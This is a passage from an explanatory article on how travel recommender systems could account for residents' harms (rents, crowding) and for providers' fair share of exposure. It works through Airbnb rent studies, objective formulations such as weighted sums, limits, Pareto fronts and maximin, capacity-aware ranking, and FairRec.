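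The measure can also misclassify visitors as locals. Someone who reviewed only one dinner in Philadelphia would have a share of 1. The study's minimum of ten reviews per user limits this problem, but the Yelp data cover only certain metropolitan areas, so a visitor whose other reviews are all from outside those areas still looks local. Even a perfect version would show only who eats at a restaurant, not whether its owner wants more tourists or its regulars want fewer.

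### What a booking might cost tenants

Higher rents are one of the few harms to residents that researchers have estimated in money. When an owner lets a flat to tourists instead of a tenant, tenants compete for fewer homes and pay more. How much of a rise in rents comes from this is hard to show, because a neighbourhood that is becoming fashionable attracts tourists and better-paid tenants at the same time.

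Barron, Kung and Proserpio (2019), in *The Effect of Home-Sharing on House Prices and Rents*, studied Airbnb listings across the United States from 2012 to 2016. Public interest in Airbnb, measured by Google searches, grew quickly everywhere, which should have increased listings most in areas that already had many restaurants and hotels in 2010. The researchers used this difference to isolate Airbnb's effect on rents, assuming that those areas had no other reason for rents to rise in step with the searches. On that assumption, 1% more listings raises rents by 0.018% in an area with the median owner-occupancy rate of 72%, which is less than a fifth of the raw correlation.

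The effect was 0.024% where 56% of homes were owner-occupied but only 0.014% where 82% were, presumably because people seldom turn the home they live in into a full-time holiday let. Barron and colleagues also found that listings reduced the number of homes available to long-term tenants but did not change the total number of homes, as would be expected if landlords were switching from long-term to holiday lets.

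*Do short-term rental platforms affect housing markets?* (Garcia-López, Jofre-Monseny and colleagues, 2020) compared 221 small areas of Barcelona with about 7,000 residents each. It estimated that 54 more active listings, about the average for an area in 2016, raised rents by 1.9%, and that 200 listings raised rents by 7% in the tenth of areas with the most Airbnb activity. Several methods gave similar results, including a separate analysis of the streets around the Sagrada Família, a major attraction outside the gentrifying centre.

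Figures like these could be converted into a cost per booking. If 54 listings raise rents by 1.9%, one listing raises them by about 0.035%. The average rent in Barcelona was €735 a month in 2015, so one listing adds about €0.26 a month to the rent of each home. Based on data in the Barcelona study, each area has roughly 1,060 rented homes, which brings the total to about €3,300 a year per listing. Assuming guests stay 120 nights a year, tenants together pay about €28 in extra rent for each of those nights, compared with the €71 a night that the average guest paid.

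That €28 is only an illustration. It would be €14 at 240 nights a year. The calculation also applies the increase to every rented home, but the study used advertised rents, and existing tenants may not pay more until their contracts end. On the other hand, people priced out of one area look for homes in the next and push up rents there too. Garcia-López and colleagues point out that comparing areas misses this effect, so their estimate is a lower bound.

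An average also hides large differences between listings. In *Airbnb and rental markets*, Duso, Michelsen and colleagues compared two reforms in Berlin. The reform that affected commercial listings had a significant effect on the rental market, but the one that mainly affected non-commercial listings did not. They estimate that each extra commercial listing displaces 0.23 to 0.37 rental homes. A night in a full-time holiday flat may therefore harm tenants considerably, while a night in the spare room of someone's home may hardly affect them.

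Even for a commercial flat, a single booking doesn't take a home away from tenants, because the owner chooses between guests and tenants based on the bookings expected over a year or more. If a recommender moves one guest from one holiday flat to another, rents will not change that week. They would change only if many such recommendations made holiday letting less profitable in an area and some owners went back to renting to tenants.

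Studies of regulation disagree about whether rents fall when short-term rental listings disappear. Wachsmuth and St-Hilaire (2024), in *Supply, demand, or stickiness?*, found that Canadian rules that reduced short-term letting caused rents to fall. According to CTV News' *Short-term rental restrictions linked to lower rents, McGill study finds*, the savings reached $55 a month in regulated neighbourhoods and $40 in neighbouring areas without rules. The Conference Board of Canada's *Airbnb Activity and Rental Markets in Canada* links such restrictions to nearly 50% fewer Airbnb listings but reports no evidence that they lowered rents.

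It is also unclear whether higher rent is a harm overall, since the tenant's loss is the landlord's gain. Barron and colleagues note that a shift of welfare from locals to outsiders may not count as a real economic cost, though it still matters to a city council. Some harms can also lower rent, so a measure that treats higher rent as harm would count them as benefits. In the model that Garcia-López and colleagues use, noise from tourist flats makes an area less pleasant to live in, which reduces what residents will pay in rent.

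### Asking the people affected

Residents can report harms such as noise directly. Barcelona's local authorities have asked people since 2011 to name the city's most important problems. Garcia-López and colleagues report that tourism came fourth on average and first in 2017. Such a poll covers any harm residents care about, including harms no one has thought to measure. But a ranking shows only how tourism compares with other problems, so tourism can move up because unemployment has fallen. The poll also misses people who have already left because of the rent, who may have lost the most.

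A bigger drawback for a recommender is that "tourism" is a single answer, so an engineer cannot tell from it whether people object to holiday flats, tour groups or cruise passengers, or in which streets. Researchers in tourism management have studied such questions for decades. Müllner and colleagues reviewed 44 publications, 24 from that field and 20 from computer science, and found that researchers in the two fields mean different things by fairness, even when they share a goal.

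| Goal | What tourism management looks for | What computer science measures |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits for the region | quality of life, jobs, long-term development | how many different places the system recommends |
| A say in decisions | shared management, partnerships | a combined fairness score for several parties |
| A healthy environment | respect for ecological limits | CO₂ emissions, how evenly visits are spread |
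| Opportunities for businesses | more ways to earn along the supply chain | exposure for new or unpopular places |

The entries on the right are easier to calculate, but each can improve while the one beside it gets worse. A system could recommend twice as many villages without creating a job in any of them. Müllner and colleagues cite work by Mudzengi and colleagues on communities near the Great Zimbabwe monument, which struggled to profit from tourism because they lacked capital and business skills. More exposure would do little for a village where nobody can afford to open a guesthouse, but a system that measured only exposure would still record it as a success.

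Findings like this come from methods that let people describe their own situation. In an interview, a researcher can ask open questions and follow up on the answers. A resident who complains about tourists may turn out to mind only the noise of suitcases at five in the morning, which is a problem with flight times rather than the number of visitors. Workshops bring together people whose interests conflict so that they can negotiate. A bar owner and the family upstairs might accept more visitors if the terrace closes at eleven. A weighted sum of their separate answers would not produce that condition. Co-design goes further by involving residents before the system exists, so that they help choose what it should measure and what limits it should respect.

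These methods also give people a part in the decision, which many value regardless of the outcome. Müllner and colleagues call this procedural fairness, as opposed to distributive fairness, which concerns who ends up with what. An index built entirely from public data could get the distribution right by luck, but residents would have no say in it.

Participation is slow, and a platform with listings in thousands of towns cannot hold a workshop in each. Retired homeowners may find it easier to attend than night-shift workers who rent. Participants may also have reasons to overlook a harm. In research on dive tourism in Malaysia that Müllner and colleagues summarise, Haddock-Fraser and Hampton found that some of those involved focused on economic gains and neglected the environment. Workshops therefore cannot replace direct measurements of reefs.

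After a workshop, an engineer still needs a measure to compute. Müllner and colleagues accept that a system cannot optimise a goal such as "less overtourism" directly and must use a measurable substitute. One option they suggest is to favour businesses with an ecolabel, because someone has already turned the goal into criteria that an inspector can check. Another is to reduce popularity bias.

### Popularity as a stand-in for harm

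Popularity can be a misleading substitute for measuring the interests of people who leave no clicks, in both busy places and quiet ones. It is tempting because every platform already has the data, but using it assumes that popular places have too many visitors and that recommending them less must therefore reduce harm.

A seaside resort may be packed and still be good for the people around it. In Mexico, Faber and Gaubert (2019) found that coastal resorts raised incomes and employment in nearby areas, although the gains were more modest for the country as a whole. Di Giacomo (2025) found nearly the opposite in Italian municipalities, where more tourism lowered the employment rate and average income while house prices rose. A popularity score could be the same in both cases. If a platform marked down the Mexican resorts for being popular, it might take work from people who want the visitors.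 (Neither result shows whether residents do want them, which is a matter for a survey.)

Before July 2017, Gaztelugatxe was a striking, little-known place with about 80,000 visitors a year, and a recommender looking for less popular alternatives to a crowded city would have suggested it. Within a year of becoming famous, it needed a booking system. Its low popularity had shown only that few people had visited so far, not how many the causeway or the local housing market could take. Bakio was fairly robust, as Batalha and Viviens found no displacement of its residents, but a site with a rare plant beside its only path might suffer lasting damage before anyone began counting.

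A place's popularity gives a platform some indication of the total harm there. In Barcelona, the estimated effect on rents was greatest in the areas with the most listings. But a recommender influences where the next visitor goes, so it needs an estimate of the effect of one more visitor, which may not be greatest in the most popular places. Duso, Michelsen and colleagues' 2021 version of *Airbnb and Rental Markets* found that in Berlin, an additional listing tended to raise rents by less in districts that already had many listings than in districts with few.

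## How can these interests be written into the system's objective?

Once a platform can estimate how much one more visitor harms residents, it has to decide how that estimate should change its recommendations. Four formulas are commonly used for this decision, and each includes a judgement about whose losses count and how much.

### A Square and a Riverside

To compare them, suppose that 1,000 tourists arrive in a town each day and each chooses between two places, a Square worth 10 to each tourist and a Riverside worth 8. When $n$ tourists visit a place, the total harm to nearby residents is $n^2/200$ in the same units, so doubling the visitors quadruples the harm.

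A recommender that considers only tourists sends everyone to the Square. The tourists gain 10,000 and the residents lose 5,000, which leaves a net value of 5,000. If $x$ tourists go to the Square and the rest go to the Riverside, the net value is

$$W = 10x + 8(1000-x) - \frac{x^2}{200} - \frac{(1000-x)^2}{200}$$

The best split depends on marginal harm, the harm that one more visitor adds. Here it is $n/100$, the derivative of $n^2/200$. A tourist sent to the Riverside instead of the Square loses 2, so the switch is worthwhile as long as marginal harm is more than 2 higher at the Square. The gap shrinks to 2 when 600 people are at the Square and 400 at the Riverside, where the marginal harms are 6 and 4. Tourists then get 9,200 and residents bear harm of 2,600, for a net value of 6,600. Compared with sending everyone to the Square, tourists lose 800 and residents gain 2,400.

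The average harm per visitor is easier to estimate, but it is $n/200$, half the marginal harm. A planner who used it by mistake would stop at 700 and 300.

### A weighted sum

The calculation above is a weighted sum in which tourists and residents count equally. If $T$ is the tourists' total value, $C$ is the residents' total cost and $w$ is the weight on residents, the system maximises

$$T - wC$$

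The best number of people at the Square is then $500 + 100/w$, up to the maximum of 1,000.

| Weight on residents | Square | Riverside | Tourists' value | Residents' cost | Net value at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 700 | 300 | 9,400 | 2,900 | 6,500 |
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 9,200 | 2,600 | 6,600 |
| 2 | 550 | 450 | 9,100 | 2,525 | 6,575 |

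A weighted sum assumes that a large enough gain for one party justifies a loss for another, even if nobody compensates the loser. The 400 tourists at the Riverside each give up 2 to benefit people they may never meet.

Merinov, Massimo and Ricci (2022), in *Sustainability Driven Recommender Systems*, tried this approach in a simulated Italian village with 20 places to visit and about 1,000 tourists a day. Their system scored each place by its value to the visitor plus $\alpha$ times an "environment utility", which was highest when the place was empty, zero when it held ten people (its capacity) and negative above that. With $\alpha$ at 0, crowding had no effect on the scores. At 0.2, environment utility rose greatly and the value to visitors fell little. At 4, the system could keep places within capacity, and it sent people to unpopular ones.

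That utility is positive below capacity, which builds in the judgement that more visitors are good for a place until it is full. The system therefore earns credit for sending a visitor to a half-empty lane, but in the town described above, harm starts with the first visitor.

### A hard limit

A limit treats harm above a certain level as unacceptable, whatever tourists would gain from it, and harm below that level as free. If $n_S$ is the number of people at the Square, the system could

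$$\text{maximise } T \quad \text{subject to} \quad n_S \le 600$$

This gives the same split of 600 and 400. The limit has a shadow price, the amount one more permitted visitor would add to the objective. A 601st place at the Square would give one tourist 10 instead of 8, so the shadow price is 2. The limit is right because 2 is also the difference in marginal harm between the two places. If the town set the limit at 800, the shadow price would still be 2, but the difference in marginal harm would be 6, so the limit would be too loose. The shadow price alone cannot show this, because it measures only the benefit tourists lose because of the limit.

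A charge equal to marginal harm produces the same result as a limit. With 600 people at the Square and 400 at the Riverside, the charges are 6 and 4. Each visit is still worth 4 to the tourist after the charge, so nobody gains by switching. The charge raises 5,200 a day, which the town could spend on residents, whereas a limit raises nothing. A recommender can also subtract the charge from its scores without making anyone pay it.

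A fixed limit works less well when demand changes. On a day with 1,500 tourists, the best split is 850 and 650, with a net value of 7,975. The old limit would send 900 people to the Riverside and reduce the net value to 7,350. A charge that follows marginal harm would adjust automatically.

Emissions can have a limit too. The earlier estimates for a 600 km trip were 72 kg by plane and 14 kg by train, so a limit of 43,000 kg lets 500 of 1,000 travellers fly while the rest take the train. If each traveller would pay €29 more to fly than to take the train, the shadow price is €29 for the extra 58 kg, or €0.50 per kilogram.

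### A set of best trade-offs

A planner can also postpone the choice by calculating the Pareto front, the set of options in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the town, it contains every split with between 500 and 1,000 people at the Square. A split with 400 people there is not on it, because it puts the same burden on residents as a split with 600 (2,600) but gives tourists less (8,800).

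The front shows a council how changing the number at the Square affects tourists and residents. Reducing the number from 1,000 to 900 lowers tourists' gains by 200 and residents' losses by 900. Reducing it from 600 to 500 also lowers tourists' gains by 200, but lowers residents' losses by only 100. The council can choose a number without discussing weights, although its choice still implies one. If it picks 700, it acts as though residents' losses count half as much as tourists' gains.

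Real problems have too many options to list, so researchers use simulation to search for the Pareto front. *Overtourism to Equilibrium* (2025) starts with 100 random policies, each a combination of seven settings, and simulates a destination for several years under each. It scores each policy on total net revenue, the final state of the environment and final social satisfaction. The search method, NSGA-II, repeatedly combines and alters the best policies to find better trade-offs.

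Someone still has to decide which outcomes to include, as with a weighted sum. Who should make the final choice, and by what voting rule, is a separate question.

### Priority to the worst-off

Another approach is to make the worst-off party as well off as possible:

$$\max_x \; \min_g \; U_g(x)$$

Here $U_g(x)$ is the utility of group $g$ when $x$ people go to the Square. Let the groups be the tourists, the residents around the Square and the residents along the Riverside. With 600 people at the Square and 400 at the Riverside, the Square's residents are worst off, with a cost of 1,800. The rule therefore selects 500 at each, where each neighbourhood has a cost of 1,250. Net value falls by 100, to 6,500, but under this rule a gain for anyone else cannot outweigh a loss for the worst-off group.

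The result depends on how the planner defines the groups. Suppose 100 households live around the Square and 900 along the Riverside, and each neighbourhood's households share its cost equally. If the planner protects the worst-off household instead of the worst-off neighbourhood, only 250 tourists go to the Square and 750 go to the Riverside. Each household then bears a cost of 3.125. The total cost to residents rises to 3,125, more than with the split of 600 and 400.

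The rule can also give one unusual case great influence. *Equity by Design?* (2026) compares two formulas that guarantee providers a minimum. One maximises the lowest utility among a recommender's users, and the other maximises the average. The first protects every user but is sensitive to outliers and hard to compute. In the town, if one household suffered badly from even a few visitors, the rule could require emptying the Square to improve that household's life slightly.

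### Why scoring each tourist separately fails

All four formulations depend on how many people go to each place, but an ordinary recommender scores options for one person at a time. Suppose the town's app subtracts yesterday's marginal harm from the value of each place. Yesterday everyone went to the Square, so the marginal harm was 10 there and 0 at the Riverside. Today the app scores the Square 0 and the Riverside 8 for every tourist, so all 1,000 go to the Riverside. Tomorrow they all go back to the Square. The net value alternates between 3,000 and 5,000, which is worse on average than doing nothing.

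A fixed penalty on the Square does not work either, because any penalty below 2 changes nothing and any above 2 sends everyone to the Riverside.

The app can solve the problem by keeping a running count of visitors and sending each new arrival to the place with the higher value after subtracting the current marginal harm. The first 200 people go to the Square, where marginal harm then reaches 2 and cancels its advantage. The remaining 800 alternate between the two places, so the Square ends up with 600 people and the other place with 400.

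*Strategic and Crowd-Aware Itinerary Recommendation* (Liu, Wood and Lim, 2019) applies a similar idea to theme parks. If an app sends every visitor on the route that had the shortest queues in the past, the queues on that route grow with each arrival. The proposed system records the routes it has given out and favours popular attractions with short expected queues. In simulations based on two Disney parks in the United States, it consistently produced shorter queues than choosing the nearest attraction, the most popular one or a combination of the two. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers simplified the simulated queues, estimating each visitor's queues only from the overlap with the previous visitor's route.

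The same problem occurs outside travel. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026) simulates recommendations for high school applicants in New York City, using data from the 2024–25 admissions cycle. When the system ignored how its advice would change demand, admission rates fell substantially as more applicants followed it, even for those who had previously had a high chance of an offer. Congestion was worst at programmes in areas where students had few other options. The paper proposes simulating the effects of recommendations before issuing them.

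A running count is enough in the town because all its tourists have the same preferences. Real tourists differ, and someone who slightly prefers the Square might take a place at nine o'clock that would have meant far more to someone arriving at noon. Balakrishnan and Wörndl describe this as a conflict within one group of stakeholders. The system therefore has to decide who gets the limited places as well as how many people go.

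Prices can solve it in principle. Erginbas, Phade and Ramchandran (2022), in *Interactive Recommendations for Optimal Allocations in Markets with Constraints*, give each item $i$ a capacity $c_i$ and a price $\lambda_i$, which is its shadow price. Each user $u$ chooses the items with the largest value of

$$\theta_{ui} - \lambda_i$$

where $\theta_{ui}$ is the reward that the user expects from the item. The provider adjusts the prices until demand fits capacity, and the places go to the people who expect to gain most from them. But people would have to judge every item, including places they have never seen, and respond again each time the prices changed. The researchers' own algorithm avoids this by assigning items directly and learning people's preferences from their feedback afterwards.

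That algorithm assumes that users accept whatever they are given. A follow-up, *Interactive Learning with Pricing for Optimal and Stable Allocations in Markets* (2022), assumes instead that users accept an item only if they expect it to be worth more than its price. This is closer to tourism, where people can still walk to the Square even if an app leaves it off its list.

People follow advice more readily when they also benefit from it. In *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025) simulated self-interested travellers who slow one another down on shared routes. Well-chosen recommendations steered them to the best outcome for the group. In the town, however, the tourists as a group are worse off at the best split, so they have a reason to ignore the app.

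### A trip planner for Perugia

Baioletti, Fagiolo and Santucci (2026), in *Optimizing Tourist Trip Design for Urban Sustainability*, used a running record to plan day trips around Perugia, a historic city in central Italy. Each simulated tourist divides 100 points among the city's sights and gives a starting point, a start time and a maximum duration. Tourists can also ask for a sight at a certain time, a minimum number of visits of one type, or lunch. The planner tries to maximise

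$$\text{satisfaction} = \sum_i r_i - P_1 - 25P_2 - P_3$$

where $r_i$ is the number of points for each sight on the trip, $P_1$ is the number of minutes outside the preferred time and $P_2$ is the number of missing visits. $P_3$ is the penalty for lunch, which is 50 if there is none and smaller if it is merely at the wrong time.

Museums and historic buildings admit a limited number of people in timed turns. When the planner adds a turn to someone's trip, it reserves a ticket, and later tourists have to wait for the next turn with space. The simplest version of the planner builds a trip one sight at a time, choosing the sight that adds the most satisfaction per minute, with waiting time counted. A queue therefore lowers a sight's score, even though the planner never optimises the city as a whole. The best version, called "hybrid", usually picks the next sight at random but gives better sights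 a higher chance. It builds 100 trips and keeps the best one.

The researchers simulated days with 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tourists, 15 times for each version. Their baseline was a planner that built feasible trips at random.

| Planner | Wait per sight, 1,000 tourists | Wait per sight, 3,000 tourists | Average satisfaction, 1,000 tourists | Average satisfaction, 3,000 tourists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
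| Hybrid | 17.6 min | 16.4 min | 11.6 | 3.7 |
| Simplest | 21.9 min | 24.6 min | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Random | 33.4 min | 31.4 min | −41.2 | −39.7 |

When the number of tourists tripled under the hybrid planner, waits became slightly shorter, but average satisfaction fell by about two thirds. With more crowding, tourists got trips that matched their wishes less well, which measuring queues alone would not show. Median satisfaction fell much less, from 19.1 to 15.7, which suggests that a minority had much worse trips, perhaps because popular turns were already full when they asked.

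The experiment does not show how much the shared record helped. All the planners used it, including the random one, so the results compare good planning with poor planning. A better test would compare the hybrid planner with and without the record. The formula also has no term for residents. Viewpoints have no visitor limit, so the planner could send hundreds of people to one right next to someone's home.

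### Where to make the change

An engineer can apply a formulation by changing a recommender's training data, its learning process or its finished recommendations (Shafiloo, Stratigi and Stefanidis, 2026, *A Survey on Multisided Fairness in Recommender Systems*).

The least intrusive approach is to change the training data and leave the algorithm as it is. The town's engineer could count every past visit to the Riverside several times, so that the model learned to rank it higher. But the Riverside would then rise in everyone's list, no matter how many people were already there.

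A change to the loss function can take the total load into account. Christakopoulou, Kawale and Banerjee (2017), in *Recommendation under Capacity Constraints*, trained models to minimise

$$(1-\alpha)\,(\text{prediction error}) + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{E_j-c_j}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of places and $c_j$ is the capacity of place $j$. $E_j$ is the number of people the model expects there, which it calculates by adding up its predicted scores for all users, each multiplied by the probability that the user follows recommendations. If it expects 800 people at a place with room for 600, the logarithm is about 200. If it expects 500, the logarithm is practically zero.

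This penalty discourages crowding but does not forbid it, and the engineer has to retrain the model when a capacity changes. It also makes the scores ambiguous, because a low score for the Square might mean that a tourist would dislike it or that too many others would like it. Re-ranking avoids this ambiguity because it leaves the original predictions unchanged, and the engineer can adjust the re-ranking step without retraining the model.

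Expedia, an online travel agency, published an early example of re-ranking for several parties. Nguyen, Dines and Krasnodebski (2017), in *A Multi-Objective Learning to re-Rank Approach to Optimize Online Marketplaces*, started from the score

$$\log u + \alpha \log p + \beta \log \frac{m}{p}$$

where $u$ is the predicted probability that the customer books the hotel, $p$ is its price and $m$ is Expedia's commission in money. The researchers describe the three terms as the interests of the customer, the hotel and Expedia. But when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the terms add up to $\log(u \times m)$, the logarithm of the commission that Expedia can expect. For example, a €100 hotel with a 10% chance of a booking and a 10% commission is worth €1.00 to Expedia. A €150 hotel with an 8% chance and a 15% commission is worth €1.80, so it moves ahead, although the customer is less likely to want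 it.

To protect customers, the researchers let the system learn $\beta$ from each hotel's features and penalised changes to the original order. They measured these changes with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of hotels that stay in the same order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. Swapping the top two of three hotels gives $(2-1)/3$, or 0.33.

On 1.5 million hotel searches from 2016, the new ranking improved NDCG for commission by 16.7% and reduced it for clicks and bookings by 5.9%. Expedia's previous method achieved the same gain in commission but reduced NDCG for clicks and bookings by 8.7%. The researchers calculated these figures on the training data, which they acknowledge is a clear weakness. The work does show that by 2017 a platform could balance several goals in one ranking, although those goals did not include residents' interests.

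The bluntest option is a hard filter, which removes the Square from the list once 600 people have gone there. It works with any model and is easy for an outsider to check, but it hides the Square from people who would have valued it most. A filter can also improve recommendations by removing places a user cannot reach. *Give the Long-tail More SPACE* (2026) combines capacity limits with a limit on each user's travel time or distance, because a place gets only "fake exposure" when it is shown to people who cannot get there.

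### Units, weights and poor proxies

A common objection is that these formulas combine interests with no shared unit, such as a resident's lost sleep and a tourist's pleasant afternoon. The problem arises even within one person's preferences. The Perugia planner treats a missing museum visit as equal to 25 minutes outside a preferred time, and another team could easily have chosen 10 or 60.

Engineers often rescale each measure to run from 0 to 1, but this hides the exchange rate between measures rather than removing it. On the town's Pareto front, tourists' value ranges from 9,000 to 10,000 and residents' cost from 2,500 to 5,000. If a planner rescales both and weights them equally, 1,000 units of tourists' value count as much as 2,500 units of residents' cost. Each unit of residents' cost therefore has a weight of 0.4 relative to a unit of tourists' value, and the split becomes 750 and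 250.

A limit avoids the conversion because it is set in visitors or kilograms, but whoever chooses it still has to compare the interests. A council that refuses a 601st visitor to the Square has decided that avoiding the extra harm is worth at least the 2 that the tourist loses. Any decision about the Square involves such a comparison, so the objection is a better reason to publish the exchange rate than to leave residents out.

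Sensitivity to weights is a more practical concern. In the town, halving or doubling the weight on residents reduces the net value by at most 100 out of 6,600, because each additional visitor does more harm than the last, which favours a more even split. The result would be much less stable if every visitor to a place did the same harm. For example, if each visitor to the Square did 3 units of harm to residents and visitors to the Riverside did none, raising the weight from 0.66 to 0.67 would move everyone from the Square to the Riverside. Engineers can look for such jumps by trying a range of weights before release.

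Large platforms also have to tune the balance between many goals. *Multi-objective Learning to Rank by Model Distillation* (2024) describes an Airbnb ranking system whose goals include bookings, cancellations by guests and hosts, rejections by hosts and the platform's long-term growth. The older version used one set of weights to train separate models and another to combine their scores. The new version trains one model to imitate a combination of those models, which leaves a single weight to tune. This makes the system easier to manage, but someone must still decide how much a cancelled stay should count against a booking.

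The most serious objection is that a system may optimise a measurable proxy that leaves out part of what people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that divides limited resources among several things people value but whose objective includes only some of them. The paper proves that if the system settles on a final state, everything missing from the objective is at its lowest possible level. Under further conditions, such as diminishing returns, people eventually end up worse off than they were at the start.

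One of their examples is a content recommender with four goals: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. If all four are equal, each is 5 and the total is 20. If the system pursues only revenue and engagement until diversity and well-being fall to zero, revenue and engagement rise to 7.1 each, but the total falls to 14.1.

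The town could have the same problem. Suppose the app adds a third place, the old Steps, which is worth 7 to each tourist, and nobody measures the harm to residents there. The app now sends 300 people to the Square, 100 to the Riverside and 600 to the Steps, and the net value measured by its objective rises from 6,600 to 7,500. But if the Steps cause harm at the same rate as the other places, residents there suffer an unrecorded harm of 1,800, and the true net value falls to 5,700. If the objective included that harm, the app would send 500 people to the Square, 300 to the Riverside and 200 to the Steps, for a net value of 6,900.

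One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is to stop the system from changing anything its objective leaves out. In the town, the app could avoid sending extra visitors to the Steps until somebody had measured the harm there. The researchers acknowledge that this is difficult when the list of things to protect is long or unknown.

Their other remedy is to update the objective regularly, so that it always includes what people currently care about most. They proved that this leads to steady improvement if the system wastes no resources and makes only small changes between updates. A travel platform that retrains every week but surveys residents once a year could easily change too much between updates.

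## How can providers be given a fair share of attention?

Unlike residents, hotels, hosts and restaurants leave some record in a travel platform's log of what they want. Airbnb hosts, for example, can turn down a guest's request, and the company has used these rejections in its rankings for years.

### Learning from rejected requests

In 2018 Grbovic and Cheng described how Airbnb personalised its search results. According to *Real-time Personalization using Embeddings* (2021), a reader's notes on their paper, the method gave bookings a positive value and rejections a negative one. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (2018) mentions a separate model that predicted whether a host would accept a request.

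Airbnb later brought these predictions together in a single model, which Tan, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning*, describe. One part of it follows a guest through six steps, from the first click to a booking that nobody cancels. The last three steps give

$$P(\text{stay}) = P(\text{request}) \times P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{request}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{accepted})$$

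Suppose 10% of guests who see a flat would request it, but its host accepts only half of requests and 90% of accepted bookings go ahead. The chance that a guest who sees the flat will stay there is 4.5%. Only 6% of guests would request a second flat, but its host accepts 95% of requests and 95% of accepted bookings go ahead. Its chance of a stay is 5.4%, so it should rank higher. Another part of the model predicts rejections, cancellations by hosts and cancellations by guests, and the final score balances these against the chance of a stay.

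Hosts' refusals provide information about them that clicks cannot. A host who keeps refusing two-night stays because they block week-long bookings could appear less often in searches for two nights, and so spend less time refusing requests. But the model mainly serves the guest and the platform. Its main goal is uncancelled bookings, and Tan and colleagues explain that a rejected guest has to start searching again. A host who refuses many requests may lose attention, whatever the reasons for refusing.

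Some of those reasons may be bad. *FairRec* (Patro, Biswas and colleagues, 2020) cites research on possible racial bias in which guests Airbnb hosts accept. If a model could infer race from other data, it might learn not to show some guests the homes of the hosts most likely to refuse them. Those guests would get fewer rejections but also have fewer homes to choose from, and the discrimination would be harder to notice.

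Rejections also come only from hosts who receive requests and decide on them individually. Hosts near the bottom of the results have few requests to reject, and those who use Instant Book accept every request automatically. To find out whether its ranking is fair to these hosts, a platform has to measure how much attention the ranking gives them.

### Three standards for four hotels

Wu, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *TFROM*, measure the exposure of an item $i$ as

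$$e_i = \sum_{u} \frac{1}{\log_2(r_{u,i}+1)}$$

where $r_{u,i}$ is the item's position in the list shown to user $u$, and the sum covers every user whose list includes it. First place counts as 1, second as 0.63 and third as 0.5, the same weights as in NDCG. A provider's exposure is the total for all its items. The weights are a convention and may be too generous to lower positions. Wu and colleagues cite research in which people largely ignored even the fifth result, but the formula gives fifth place 0.39.

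Suppose a site lists four hotels, the Grand, the Park, the Station and the Mill, with quality scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6. It shows two of them to each of 100 travellers, who all agree with the scores. First places provide 100 units of exposure and second places provide 63, for a total of 163. The table shows four ways to share these units among the hotels. Under the guaranteed minimum, each hotel gets at least half an equal share, and the site otherwise serves travellers as well as it can. The last row shows the sum of each hotel's exposure times its quality, compared with the total for the ordinary ranking.

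| Hotel | Quality | Ordinary ranking | Equal exposure | In proportion to quality | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand | 9 | 100 | 41 | 49 | 100 |
| Park | 8 | 63 | 41 | 43 | 22 |
| Station | 7 | 0 | 41 | 38 | 20 |
| Mill | 6 | 0 | 41 | 33 | 20 |
| Value to travellers | | 100% | 87% | 89% | 96% |

The ordinary ranking gives the Station no exposure, although it is nearly as good as the Park. Equal exposure corrects this but does not reward the Grand for being better. Patro and colleagues object that equal exposure could discourage providers from improving and make recommendations much worse.

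Giving hotels exposure in proportion to quality rewards improvement, but the result depends on where the quality scale starts. If the site subtracted 5 from every score, the hotels would score 4, 3, 2 and 1. The Mill's exposure would fall from 33 to 16, even though the order of the hotels and the gaps between their scores would stay the same. A star rating has no natural zero, so somebody has to choose where the scale starts.

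Patro and colleagues prefer to guarantee each provider a minimum amount of exposure, which they compare to a minimum wage. In this example, travellers lose the least under that approach, but nearly all of the redistributed exposure comes from the Park. The Park loses almost two thirds of its exposure, while the Grand keeps every first place. A site could spread the loss by moving the Grand down some lists, but travellers would then lose more.

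The losses are this large only because all the travellers have the same taste. If 30 of them preferred the Mill, the site could meet most of the Mill's guarantee by recommending it to those 30, and they would be better off.

### How FairRec guarantees a minimum

FairRec, the algorithm that Patro and colleagues designed, looks for such matches. It treats recommendation as a problem of sharing out goods, in which each customer must receive a list of $k$ different products. For simplicity, it counts every appearance in a list as one unit of exposure, whatever the position. With $m$ customers and $n$ producers, there are $mk$ places to fill, so the highest minimum that every producer could have is $mk/n$, rounded down. The platform chooses a fraction $\alpha$ of this and sets the guarantee at

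$$\ell = \left\lfloor \frac{\alpha m k}{n} \right\rfloor$$

The algorithm then works in two phases. In the first, it makes $\ell$ copies of each product and puts the customers in an arbitrary order. They take turns, and each receives the available product that suits them best and is not yet on their list. The second phase begins when the copies run out, or when the customer whose turn it is already has every product that remains. The customers keep taking turns, now with no limit on copies, until all the lists are full.

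Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev each get a list of two of the four hotels, and every hotel is guaranteed at least one appearance. In the first phase, Ana gets the Grand, Ben the Park, Chloe the Station and Dev the Mill. In the second, Ana gets the Park and the other three get the Grand. The Grand appears on all four lists, the Park on two, and the Station and the Mill on one each.

Dev has done worst, with hotels worth 15 in total, while Ana's are worth 17. FairRec limits such differences with a rule called "envy-freeness up to one item". If $V_u(A)$ is the total value of list $A$ to customer $u$, then for any two customers $u$ and $w$,

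$$V_u(A_u) \ge V_u(A_w) - \max_{p \in A_w} V_u(p)$$

In words, $u$ must like their own list at least as much as $w$'s list without its best item. Dev values Ana's list without the Grand at 8, which is less than the 15 for Dev's own list, so the rule holds here. Taking turns ensures that it always holds. Ana picks first and may take something Dev would have preferred, but Dev picks before Ana's second turn, so Dev likes their own first pick at least as much as Ana's second. The same is true in every later round, so Dev can envy only Ana's first pick.

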